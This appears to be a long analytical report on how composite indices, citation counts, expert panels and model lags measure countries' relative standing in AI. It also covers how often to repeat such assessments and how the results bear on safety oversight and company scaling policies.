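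The two indices also show opposite trends in the American lead. In the Chinese index, it shrank from 22.0 points in 2023 to 20.0 in 2024 and 18.0 in 2025. In Stanford HAI's published scores, it grew from 29.9 points in 2023 to 41.7 in 2024. But the scores for those two years come from different editions, and the later edition uses a revised set of indicators, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025).

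The revision seems to have changed past rankings as well. Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) lists Britain third and India fourth for 2023, based on the earlier edition. Outlook Business, reporting on the later edition, lists Britain sixth and India seventh for the same year. India's rise from seventh to third would have been a rise of one place if measured from the earlier edition.

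Harvard's index covers 25 countries and five technologies. Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, publish the weights and measures behind the AI score:

| Pillar | Weight | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications |
| Algorithms | 15% | Notable models |
| Computing power | 15% | Ranked supercomputers |
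| Data | 15% | Internet users and broadband connections |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | Results on model tests |
| Global role | 2.5% | Part in AI summits and similar efforts |
| Regulation | 2.5% | AI laws passed |

In the index, internet users and broadband connections carry more weight than the accuracy of a country's best models. Only the publications, notable models and test results, which together make up 45% of the score, are much use for judging research. Rosenbach and colleagues admit that publications are an imperfect measure of talent and that they use supercomputers in place of better data on computing power. They present the index as a framework for comparison, not a conclusive ranking.

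The United States leads in all five technologies Harvard assesses, but the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker ranks China first in 66 of 74, according to the University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025). Both results can be correct because the tracker counts only highly cited research, while Harvard also counts money, infrastructure and many other factors. The tracker's result is more relevant to a question about research.

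### Why South Korea's rank varies

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, produces the readiness index mentioned earlier. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) explain that it used to measure how ready a government was to use AI in public services, but now measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. The new edition covers 195 countries with 69 indicators. The table also uses South Korea's ranks from Asia Business Daily's *Policy Leadership but Infrastructure Falls Short... Korea's AI Readiness Overtaken by China* (2025) and from the report on the country by Harvard's Belfer Center, *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025).

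| Index | Edition or data | South Korea's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Insights | 2024 edition | 3rd |
| Oxford Insights | December 2025 version | 8th |
| Stanford HAI | 2023 data, earlier edition | 7th |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 data | 4th |
| Harvard, AI only | Mostly 2023 data | 9th |
| Harvard, all five technologies | Mostly 2023 data | 5th |

Harvard's AI score favours large countries because it mostly uses totals, such as all publications and all internet users. South Korea has a small population and, by the Belfer Center's account, low private investment. It does much better in the combined score for five technologies than in AI alone, because semiconductors, its strongest field, make up 35% of the combined score. Stanford HAI includes some measures that don't depend on size, such as the concentration of AI talent, and its earlier edition also counted semiconductor exports.

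South Korea fell in the Oxford Insights ranking when the new question was introduced. The country scored 96 out of 100 for policy but ranked 17th in infrastructure and 30th in the use of AI by government. Oxford Insights replaced the December version of the ranking in January, and China moved from sixth to eighth. Iida and colleagues think even the revised rank is too low for China, because outsiders can see so little of what it does.

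Scaling also adds noise. When one country is far ahead on most indicators, all the others have scores close to zero, and small differences decide their ranks. Stanford HAI scores South Korea only 0.6 points above Britain but 61 points below the United States. In a worked example by Rosenbach and colleagues, an imaginary country scores 6.10 for AI, and 1.35 of those points come from its global role, which has a weight of just 2.5%, so such a country could rise several places by attending more summits.

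With so many rankings, a government can usually find one that favors it. MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026) summarizes a statement in which a ministry highlighted the country's third place in notable models and its first place in patents per person.

### A change of weights that reverses the order

Suppose an assessor compares countries A and B on three indicators. The highest values in the world are 50 top-cited papers, 10,000 leading researchers and 40 notable models, and the lowest value for each indicator is zero. All these numbers are invented.

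| | Country A | Country B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-cited papers | 30 | 15 | 60 | 30 |
| Leading researchers | 3,000 | 4,000 | 30 | 40 |
| Notable models | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
| Index, equal weights | – | – | 38.3 | 40.0 |
| Index, weights of 40%, 30% and 30% | – | – | 40.5 | 39.0 |

Country B leads with equal weights. If the assessor raises the weight for papers to 40%, perhaps because the question is about research, country A leads. Both weightings are easy to defend, so the index can't be used to determine which country is ahead.

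A change in a third country can also reverse the order of A and B. Suppose the world leader doubles its notable models to 80, while A and B stay the same. Their scores for models fall to 12.5 and 25. With equal weights, A now scores 34.2 overall and B 31.7, so A overtakes B. An assessor can prevent this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance and keeping them for later editions.

### Reporting a range of ranks

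A single rank hides this uncertainty, so the assessor should report how the ranks change across all reasonable weights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2005) discusses such tests in a handbook on composite indicators, under the name of sensitivity analysis. The procedure is simple:

1. Agree on limits for each weight before looking at the results.
2. Have a program draw several thousand sets of weights at random within those limits.
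3. Rank the countries with each set.
4. Report each country's best and worst rank, and how often it has each one.

In the example above, suppose the experts agree that each indicator should carry at least 20% of the total weight, so no weight can exceed 60%. Suppose the comparison also includes the world leader, which scores 100 on every indicator, and a country D, which scores 30, 40 and 35.

| | Range of ranks | How often |
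|---|---|---|
| World leader | 1 | Always first |
| Country B | 2–3 | Second 66%, third 34% |
| Country A | 2–4 | Second 34%, third 42%, fourth 23% |
| Country D | 3–4 | Third 23%, fourth 77% |

The world leader's rank is the same under every permitted set of weights. B is always ahead of D because it does at least as well on every indicator, but A can rank anywhere from second to fourth, depending on the weights. The percentages show how much of the permitted range of weights gives each result. They aren't the probability that A is second, since nobody knows the "true" weights.

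Weights are only one source of uncertainty, so the assessor should also test the ranking with other plausible indicators, scaling methods and treatments of missing data. If the publisher of an index won't release the scaled scores, outsiders can't run these tests, and the ranking deserves less trust.

### Letting a panel weigh the findings

Two of the nine projects in Puerta Pereira's comparison, including Stanford HAI's yearly report, present their findings without combining them into an overall score. A panel can work from these separate findings by asking what each one measures and in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

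The National Academies concluded from their three experiments that no method was sufficient by itself. They advised panels to use several qualitative and quantitative methods, keep the methods as independent as possible, and check the results against one another. Panel members should therefore write down their view of each subfield before seeing the indicators, and the panel should publish any later changes with the reasons.

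When the methods disagree, the panel should first check that the methods cover the same research, countries and years. Differences in coverage may explain much of the disagreement, and known errors in the methods may explain the rest. For example, experts might put the United States ahead in language research while paper counts favour China. Company secrecy lowers the American count, so the panel might reasonably side with the experts, provided they weren't mostly American.

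Sometimes neither check helps, as with the Korean experts who put Europe ahead of China in basic AI research. A panel could then ask specialists from other countries to read a random sample of papers with the authors' names removed. If it can't do that, it should report that the experts and the indicators disagree, and lower its confidence. Averaging the two results would produce a tie that neither method found.

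### How closely peer review and citations agree

In Britain's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework, panels of academics grade work from every university, and funding bodies use the results to help decide how to share out public research money. *The Metric Tide* (2015), an independent review, compared the grades from the 2014 exercise with citation counts and other indicators, paper by paper. It found weak agreement and concluded that indicators could not replace the panels.

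Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic Analysis of Agreement between Metrics and Peer Review in the UK REF*, argued that comparing single papers was the wrong test, because the REF exists to judge universities. They compared whole institutions and allowed for the differences that would arise if a second panel graded the same work. Citations then agreed quite well with the panels in physics, clinical medicine and public health, though less well in many other fields.

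The American immunology panel also found better agreement on countries than on individuals. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large group, so national comparisons should be more accurate still. But shared errors, such as those from home bias or company secrecy, would remain. The British results also don't show that citations work well for AI, where much of the important research is unpublished.

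Some of the British panels, including those for physics and clinical medicine, had citation data when they graded the work. Part of the agreement between panel grades and citation indicators may therefore come from reviewers who looked at the data.

### When agreement is worth little

Experts on AI have the same problem, because they read the news and have probably seen several national rankings before anyone asks for their opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that experts and citation counts are each right about the leading country 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the experts copy the citation ranking half the time, that falls to 86%. If they always copy it, agreement adds nothing to the original 80%.

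Published indices also draw on one another and on shared sources. Harvard's figures for notable models and AI laws come from Stanford HAI's yearly report, and its publication data come partly from the Australian tracker. Harvard and Stanford HAI count supercomputers from the same public list. The Belfer Center's report on South Korea cites the IITP's expert survey as evidence of the country's rapid progress. Someone who read all of these could easily think four or five studies had confirmed a result that rests on two.

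To check whether published rankings have influenced the experts, an assessor can ask which rankings they know and compare the answers of those who know them with the answers of those who don't. Asking about narrow subfields can also reduce this influence, because few published rankings cover them. The most useful answers name particular papers or laboratories, which others can check.

### Writing the verdict

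A verdict should give a separate finding for each subfield, in a form like this:

*On [date], [country] was [ahead of, level with or behind] [country] in [subfield], judged by [kind of lead]. Our confidence is [high, moderate or low] because [reason]. We would change this finding if [evidence].*

The panel also needs to define its levels of confidence, or readers will supply their own definitions. These would do:

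- **High:** methods with different weaknesses agree, and the same country leads under every reasonable choice of rules and weights.
- **Moderate:** most of the evidence points the same way, but one plausible error could reverse the finding.
- **Low:** the evidence is old, thin or contradictory.

Here is how part of a verdict on the United States and China might look in December 2026, using evidence from the earlier sections:

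| Subfield | Finding | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision research | China leads in highly cited papers | Moderate; China passed the US in 2017, but the count ends in 2019 | A newer count with the US ahead |
| Robotics research | China may lead in highly cited papers | Low; it had only just passed the US when the count ended | A newer count, or a poll of experts in third countries, with the US ahead |
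| Language research | Too close to call | Low; the US led in papers in 2019, but its companies now publish less | A clear result from a poll of experts in third countries |
| General-purpose models | The US leads by at least three months | High for the leader, moderate for the gap | A Chinese model that comes first on private tests in more than one country |
| Hacking by AI models | The US leads by roughly four to seven months | High; American and British government tests and a private estimate agree | A Chinese model that matches the best American one in the same government tests |

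The table has no row for AI as a whole. If a minister insists on an overall judgement, the panel should ask what decision it will inform and weight the subfields accordingly. A defence ministry worried about cyberattacks would care most about the last row, while a science ministry deciding which university departments to expand would care more about the first three.

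## Deciding how often to repeat the assessment

The National Academies concluded in 2000 that repeating an assessment every three to five years could probably detect important changes in a field, but that yearly repeats probably couldn't, because major fields of research change slowly. This was an informed guess, because nobody had yet repeated any of the three experiments and the committee had no measured rate of change.

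Assessments must be far enough apart for the change between them to exceed the measurement error, but each result must also arrive before the decision it is supposed to inform. These conditions can conflict. A five-year interval probably satisfied both in mathematics in the 1990s. In AI, a government that waits until it is sure of a change may have made its decision by then.

### The shortest useful interval

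Suppose an assessor measures an indicator twice. Each measurement has a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares. Chance alone rarely produces a difference more than twice that size, so dividing this threshold by the yearly change gives the time a real change needs to stand out:

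shortest useful interval ≈ 2 × standard error of the difference ÷ yearly change

The American count among the 100 most-cited AI papers fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, an average of six papers a year. The standard error of a count out of 100 is √(100 × share × (1 − share)), which is 4.8 papers for 2021 and 5.0 for 2024. The standard error of the difference is then about 6.9 papers. The shortest useful interval between assessments is the time the count takes to change by twice that error, which is 2 × 6.9 ÷ 6, or about 2.3 years.

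The Chinese count rose more slowly, from 33 to 41, so its interval is 5.1 years. This increase of eight papers has a standard error of nearly seven and could easily be luck, though Stanford HAI lists it among the highlights of its chapter.

These calculations assume that the 100 papers behave like a random sample. Stanford HAI lists all 100 rather than sampling them, but chance affects which good papers become famous. If several papers on the list come from one laboratory or cover one fashionable topic, the real error is larger than the formula suggests. Australia's count rose from two in 2023 to 14 in 2024, a change of more than three standard errors. Australian AI research is very unlikely to have become seven times better in a year, so the counts are probably noisier than a random sample, and 2.3 years is a minimum.

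Another reason to wait longer is that a real change of exactly twice the standard error has only an even chance of measuring above the threshold. For an 80% chance, the real change has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes 3.2 years for the American count. That is within the National Academies' range, so their advice works well for indicators based on small samples.

A yearly count can detect change if it includes enough papers. If the American share of the top 1,000 papers were falling at the same pace, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 percentage points and the interval between counts would be about nine months.

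A larger sample doesn't correct errors in the database, though. In Hung's data, China's share of all AI papers rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, or about 1.2 points a year. The missing country records in OpenAlex cut China's apparent share in Stanford HAI's figures by 5.4 points in a single year. At the average rate in Hung's data, a real change of that size would take about four years.

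### Ratings, researchers and models

The same formula can be applied to the Korean expert ratings of AI if we assume 100 respondents and a standard deviation of 10 points. Each average then has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.4 points. In Bong's figures, China's rating rose 4.4 points between 2018 and 2022, or 1.1 a year, which gives an interval of 2.6 years between surveys. But most of that rise came in the first year. At the pace since 2019, the interval would be about 12 years, so the changes from one year to the next in a survey of this size are mostly noise.

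Asking the same experts each time would help, because an expert who scores harshly usually does so every time, and the harshness cancels out of the difference between editions. If an expert's scores in two editions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.4 points to 1.0, and the interval falls from 2.6 years to 1.8.

The American share of elite researchers fell about four points a year between the 2022 and 2025 NeurIPS conferences. Because co-authors often work together, MacroPolo's older sample of 867 authors provided only about as much information as 186 independent authors would. Applying that ratio to the authors Carnegie traced gives a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval of just over a year between assessments. This calculation ignores any bias from untraced authors.

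American models' lead on Arena shrank from about 9% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Suppose each model's rating has a standard error of five points, or about 0.3% of a typical rating. A change in the lead depends on four ratings, two at each date, so its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. At the average pace over those 13 months, the lead would change by two standard errors in about ten weeks, so the interval between assessments could be that short.

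| Indicator | Change | Change per year | Standard error of the difference | Shortest useful interval | Wait for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American papers in the top 100 | 64 → 46, 2021–24 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 2.3 years | 16 months |
| Chinese papers in the top 100 | 33 → 41, 2021–24 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 5.1 years | 16 months |
| Elite researchers working in the US | 46.4% → 34.2%, 2022–25 | 4.1 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 years | 10 months |
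| Korean experts' rating of China | 88.1 → 92.5, 2018–22 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points | 2.6 years | 14 months |
| American lead on Arena | 9% → 1.7%, 2024–25 | 6.7 points | 0.7 points | 10 weeks | Days |

The formula works only for steady trends, and the Arena lead hasn't been steady. It was 2.7% in March 2026, one percentage point more than in February 2025. From those two figures, the formula gives an interval of nearly a year and a half between assessments. But Stanford HAI reports that American and Chinese models have traded the top place several times since early 2025, and an assessor who looked only at those two dates would have missed these changes.

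The lead in March 2026 was only 39 rating points, according to The Next Web (2026), a gap that a single good release could close. For models, the practical limit on how often to repeat the assessment is therefore how often companies release new ones, rather than how precisely models can be measured.

### How old the findings are when someone uses them

By the time a new edition appears, the findings officials are using are as old as the time between editions plus the wait for results. If a panel meets every five years and takes eight months, those findings can be more than five and a half years old. South Korea's science ministry does only slightly better. Financial News' *The Widening Technology Gap Between South Korea and China* (2026) discussed the results of the ministry's 2024 assessment in late February 2026, just after they came out. If the next edition takes as long, officials will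 still be relying on judgements from 2024 at the start of 2028.

Citation counts can be older still. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* includes a year only after citations have had three years to build up, so its chart ends in 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the last weeks of that year, so the chart can't help an official who wants to know who leads in chatbot research.

Publishing sooner also has a drawback, because early data are incomplete. Stanford HAI's April report counted 95 notable models for 2025, down from 98 for 2024. It used a copy of Epoch AI's database from February 12, six weeks after the year ended. Using the later American and Chinese counts from Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* web page would raise the 2025 total to about 109. The reported decline may have appeared only because Epoch AI hadn't added some of the 2025 models yet.

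An assessor can partly resolve the conflict between precision and speed by publishing every year but comparing each year with three years earlier. The assessor would compare the American top-100 count for 2024 with the count for 2021, and the count for 2025 with the count for 2022. The National Academies' objection to annual assessments applies to comparisons between consecutive years, where it is usually right.

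### A lead that changed hands between two surveys

In Stan's account of the Carnegie study, the United States led China in elite researchers by 46% to 27% in 2022 and trailed by 34% to 41% in 2025. China took the lead within three years, the shortest interval between assessments that the National Academies recommended. A government that surveyed researchers every five years, starting in 2022, would not have detected the change until at least 2027.

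If the change was steady, yearly surveys would have shown an American lead of 19 points, then about 10, then about 2, and then a Chinese lead of 7. Officials would have had about two years' warning. Counting the untraced authors could still reverse the final result, but it could hardly cancel a trend this strong unless the share of Americans among them had risen just as fast.

### The forecast of 2019

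If assessors could predict when one country would overtake another, they could repeat their work less often. The best-known attempt in AI is *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, by Cady and Etzioni at the Allen Institute for AI. They analysed more than two million AI papers from before 2019, calculated each country's share of the most-cited papers in each year, and extended a straight line fitted to the last five years. They projected that China would draw level with the US in 2019 in the most-cited half of papers, in early 2020 in the top 10%, and in 2025 in the top 1%.

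The date for the top 10% was a good prediction. KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* reports that the newspaper Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier later made their own count, using about 800 keywords to find AI papers. China led that count from 2019. In 2021 it had 7,401 papers in the top 10%, 1.7 times the American number, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's AI Research Surpasses the US in Both Quantity and Quality*. Poleg also finds that China has overtaken the United States.

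This success is only weak evidence for the method. In 2018 the United States had 29% of the top 10% and China had 26.5%, but China's share was rising steeply, so almost any reasonable forecast would have put China ahead within a few years.

Forecasting the date for the top 1% required extending the line by seven years, and the resulting date was probably much too late. Murdick and colleagues put the crossing in 2018, before the Allen Institute made its forecast. CSET found the two countries level in the top 5% in 2019, and ASBMB's *China publishes the most high quality science*, an article in a biochemists' magazine, reports that China led by two to one in the top 1% in 2022. A long extension magnifies any error in the slope. If the gap had been closing 50% faster than the fitted line implied, China would have drawn level in late 2022 instead of 2025.

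Other choices could also have moved the date. Cady and Etzioni counted an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu. That rule excluded the Allen Institute itself, at allenai.org, and government laboratories with .gov addresses, but included any German company with a .com address. Cady and Etzioni acknowledge that their rules are approximate, and companies wrote few of the papers, but missing whole groups of American institutions would tend to make the crossing appear earlier.

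The forecast is hard to check because the later counts use other databases and rules. Even two counts from the same source can be hard to reconcile. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives the United States 36% of highly cited AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and China 31%. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's figures are 24% and 33%. The two periods have four years in common, so the American share would have had to fall to about 10–15% in 2023 and 2024 to produce this result, and no other indicator shows such a fall. A change in ETO's data probably explains much of the difference.

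Anyone who publishes a forecast should therefore save a copy of the data, decide in advance how to judge the forecast, and give a range of dates. The latest Korean figures show how wide that range can be. Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese-language news, reports that China was 1.4 years behind the United States in strategic technologies in 2024, 0.8 years less than in 2022. At that rate, the gap would close around 2028. But if each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 years, an invented but modest figure, the data are consistent with anything from China catching up in under two years to never catching up.

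Predicting which research areas will grow has gone somewhat better than predicting dates. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded several teams to predict growth from 2011 to 2017. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) reports that none fully met the programme's accuracy requirements, though later work met them in most fields. Murdick and Klavans now sort papers into roughly 100,000 communities that cite the same earlier work, and predict how many citations each community's papers will receive.

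A test of whether the method carries over from one period to another found that equations fitted to the 2021 map explained 60% of the variation in the 2018 map, compared with 67% for equations fitted to the 2018 map itself. That is impressive, but the test ran backward in time, so it is weaker evidence about forecasting than it first appears. Murdick and Klavans say that the model can separate promising areas from unpromising ones but can't forecast individual breakthroughs. An assessor could use the model to decide which subfields to look at more often.

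### Does AI research change slowly?

Established researchers seldom move, which is the best evidence that a country's standing changes slowly. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found that 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, and 87% of this group were still at American institutions in September 2022. In Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin were still in the United States after six years. At that rate, it would take about 30 years for half of them to leave. Universities take even longer to build, and a student who starts a first degree today may need ten years to become an independent researcher.

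Some differences between countries also seem to last. Murdick and Klavans measured how quickly each country's researchers move into communities with high predicted impact and out of those with low predicted impact. India and China were at or near the top in all three periods studied, while the United States and the European Union stayed in the bottom third. This may partly reflect where each started, since a country that already does a lot of work in the best areas has less room to expand there.

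But the lead in a field can change even if no researchers move between countries. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025, so about 63% or more of the 2025 authors weren't on the 2022 list. China took the lead because it added new authors faster. Mathematics wasn't growing this fast in the 1990s, which is probably why the National Academies' claim seemed obvious to their panels.

The flow of people between countries can also change faster than the totals. Stanford HAI estimates that the number of AI specialists moving to the United States each year has fallen 89% since 2017, including 80% in the latest year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved two years ago and 11 last year. Databases often record recent moves late, which could exaggerate the drop. If even half of it is real, a survey every three years could miss the start of a major change.

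Research topics change faster still. Murdick and Klavans describe a research community in their 2018 map that used generative adversarial networks to edit images. In this technique, one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. By 2021 the community had split into groups working on video repair, biometric security, video compression and the inner workings of the networks, and the countries' shares differed from group to group. A single figure for "computer vision" would not have shown the split or the differences in countries' shares.

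Distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers, can change test scores within months without much change in a country's underlying research ability. Research done by AI could change that ability more. If AI systems do more of the work, a country's progress will depend less on how many people it has trained and more on how much computing power it can give those systems. Training a generation of researchers takes a decade, but a country can gain or lose access to a large number of chips in a year.

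People and institutions change slowly, as the National Academies said, and this is still a good reason not to convene a panel every few months. But the Academies were probably wrong to assume that a country's relative position must change just as slowly. In AI, newcomers can outnumber established researchers within three years, and a new method can make an old strength much less valuable.

### A mixed schedule

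Since the indicators change at such different speeds, it makes little sense to update them all at once. South Korea's state software policy institute reached a similar conclusion about technology forecasting. SPRi's *디지털 미래기술 전망 2025* recommends tracking technologies in real time as well as through annual updates, and combining expert judgement with checks on how accurate past forecasts were. For national standing in AI, a reasonable schedule would be:

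| Evidence | How often | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores and lags | At every major release, with a summary each quarter | The range over the past year |
| Papers and researchers | Every year | The figure from three years earlier |
| Expert panel | Every two or three years | The panel's own view of the previous date |
| Extra review | Within six weeks of an event on a list | The last panel's finding for that subfield |

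The panel should score the previous date again because its members will have changed. If the last panel gave China 85 and the new one gives it 90, the new members may simply be more generous. Asking them where China stood three years ago gives two scores from the same people. They will also know things that the earlier panel couldn't, such as which of the methods that were new then turned out to matter.

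An extra review should cover only the subfields that the event affects, or it will take as long as a full assessment. The assessor should publish the list of events in advance, because otherwise officials can call for a review whenever the news suits their budget request. A list for the United States and China might include these:

- A model from the trailing country comes first on private tests in more than one country.
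- The average model lag over a year doubles or halves.
- A yearly count shows a new leader by more than twice the standard error, and a second indicator with different weaknesses agrees.
- A government makes a large change to its rules on chips, visas or the publication of research.
- In a short yearly poll, a third of experts name the same new method as likely to replace the leading one.

The third event requires a second indicator because false alarms become more likely as the number of indicators grows. An indicator whose true value hasn't changed still has about a 5% chance of moving by more than twice its standard error. With 20 independent indicators, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 64%. An assessor who called a review each time would hold an unnecessary one in most years.

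### Trying the schedule on recent events

Suppose two governments had started in 2022, one with a panel every five years and the other with the mixed schedule.

| Event | Panel every five years | Mixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| China passes the US in elite researchers by 2025 | Not noticed before 2027 | Yearly counts show the lead shrinking, then changing hands |
| A Chinese model briefly matches the best American one, February 2025 | Not noticed | Recorded, but no review |
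| Kimi K3 narrows the gap on a well-known index from 16 points to three, July 2026 | Not noticed | Recorded, but no review, since its lag of about three months was normal |
| OpenAlex loses many country records in its 2024 data | No effect | Possible false alarm about papers |

The mixed schedule does better on researchers, probably the most important of the four changes. It also avoids a review in July 2026, when news outlets announced that China had erased the American lead. Stronger American models came out over the next few months, so a review started that week might have been out of date before it was finished.

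The last row shows a drawback of counting every year, since a government that only convened panels would never have seen the false drop in China's share. The rule about a second indicator would probably have prevented a review, because China's share of the top 100 papers rose in the same year. The assessor should still recalculate earlier years whenever a database changes, before anyone compares them with the latest year.

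This test makes the schedule look somewhat better than it is, since it is easy to design rules that handle events everyone already knows about. A harder case is the rise of statistical translation around 1990. There were no test scores to track across countries, and few papers to count. The yearly poll might have helped, but even Carbonell's panel of specialists had barely noticed the method. Probably fewer than a third of experts would have named it that year. A third might have named it two or three years later, still sooner than a panel on a five-year cycle could have reported it.

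## Using the results in safety oversight

People who oversee AI safety may want to know how long they can safely wait, when a dangerous ability will become widely available, whether a company is right about its rivals, or where to find safety researchers. Some of the measures behind a country's overall rank are useful for answering these questions. The rank itself is of little use, and overseers rarely need to know which country leads overall.

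### A lead as time for safety work

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, which he calls "pacing". He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models behave as intended.

A country that slows down alone can lose its lead. The simplest check is a subtraction:

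remaining lead = model lag − planned delay

Suppose American officials want six months to test a new kind of model before companies build anything stronger. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. It adds about two months because American companies hold their best models back for longer. Raschka puts the lag for the best Chinese open-weight model at three months.

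| Estimate of China's lag | Months | Lead left after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 | −3 months |
| Epoch AI's average | 7 | 1 month |
| The same, plus unreleased American models | 9 | 3 months |

The plan passes under the seven-month estimate and fails under the three-month one. Both estimates are reasonable, so the measure isn't good enough to approve or reject a six-month delay. It is good enough to approve a one-month delay, which passes in every row, and to reject a two-year delay, which fails in every row.

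Officials should therefore ask how likely it is that the lag is shorter than the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is equally likely to be anything from three to nine months. A six-month delay would then have a one-in-two chance of erasing the lead, and a four-month delay would have a one-in-six chance.

Slowing down gives the same total delay as stopping. If American companies work at half speed and China continues as before, a three-month lead lasts six months. But the Americans do three months' worth of work in that time, so they gain only three months of delay.

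All this assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on what American companies do, which is probably wrong. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. The estimate starts with computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation then cuts that lead by about half. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so the 13-month figure is much less certain than the measured lag.

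If the argument is right, the kind of delay officials choose matters a lot. When American companies keep working but release their models later, Chinese laboratories have fewer new models to learn from, and the real gap may not shrink at all, even though the public lag would. Suppose the lag is three months and both sides hold models back for one month. If the Americans start waiting seven months, the best public Chinese model will appear to be three months ahead, although nothing has changed inside the laboratories. An official who watched only public scores might end the delay because they mistook the later release dates for a real loss of the American lead.

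In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months is the wrong thing to protect. He estimates the American advantage in computing power at nine to one, and thinks a leading American laboratory might do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one at the same level. At that speed, if the US fell three months behind, it would catch up in a little over three months.

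If American laboratories work nearly twice as fast, we would expect their lead to grow, but it has stayed at a few months. The most likely explanation is that China gets much of the benefit of American research by following it. Parrack similarly calls the lead "functionally illusory" if others can steal or distil the models. A government that wants to use its lead as a safety margin should therefore find out how well its companies protect their models, which no measure of national standing covers.

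### Warning of dangerous abilities elsewhere

When one company's model acquires a dangerous ability, others usually follow. A model lag gives a rough date:

expected date = date the leader reached the ability + lag

Suppose an American company finds on March 1 that its new model can break into well-defended networks. AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so one could do the same between July and October. Hospitals and power companies should aim to fix their systems by July, since fixing them too early does much less harm than fixing them too late.

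A model's country of origin hardly matters for safety oversight. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it after release. The best open-weight model is now Chinese, but an American one with the same ability would be just as dangerous. Officials need to know how far the best open-weight model from any country lags behind the most capable models when tested with its refusals removed.

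They also need to know when the leader reached the ability, which may be long before the public learns of it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. If the company in the example had announced its finding only at a release in May, hospitals would have lost two of their four months.

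Some of this information already reaches the public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly. The rule covers automated research and sabotage by AI systems, but not hacking or weapons as such. Extending it to hacking and weapons would give the public earlier warning of those risks.

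The measure is good enough for hacking, where government and private testers broadly agree on the lag, but much weaker for biological weapons. The general and cybersecurity lags differ by months, so neither can be assumed to apply to biology. The danger is also harder to test. Anthropic's threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. A high score on a biology exam doesn't establish that a model could do this, so a short lag on the exam doesn't establish that a rival's model soon will.

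### Decisions that depend on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This commitment applied regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

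Anthropic gives a fuller reason in the July version. If one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do useful safety research. The company therefore separated what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic will do |
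|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
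| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly more, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to catch up, not necessarily with a delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped double the rate of AI progress. This threshold is high enough that the first two commitments don't apply to an ordinary new model.

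National standing is nearly useless for these clauses because Anthropic's closest competitors are American. Anthropic could be nine months ahead of every Chinese company but only two weeks ahead of OpenAI. Applying the first clause requires a measure of the lag between companies that includes unreleased models, which outsiders can't calculate.

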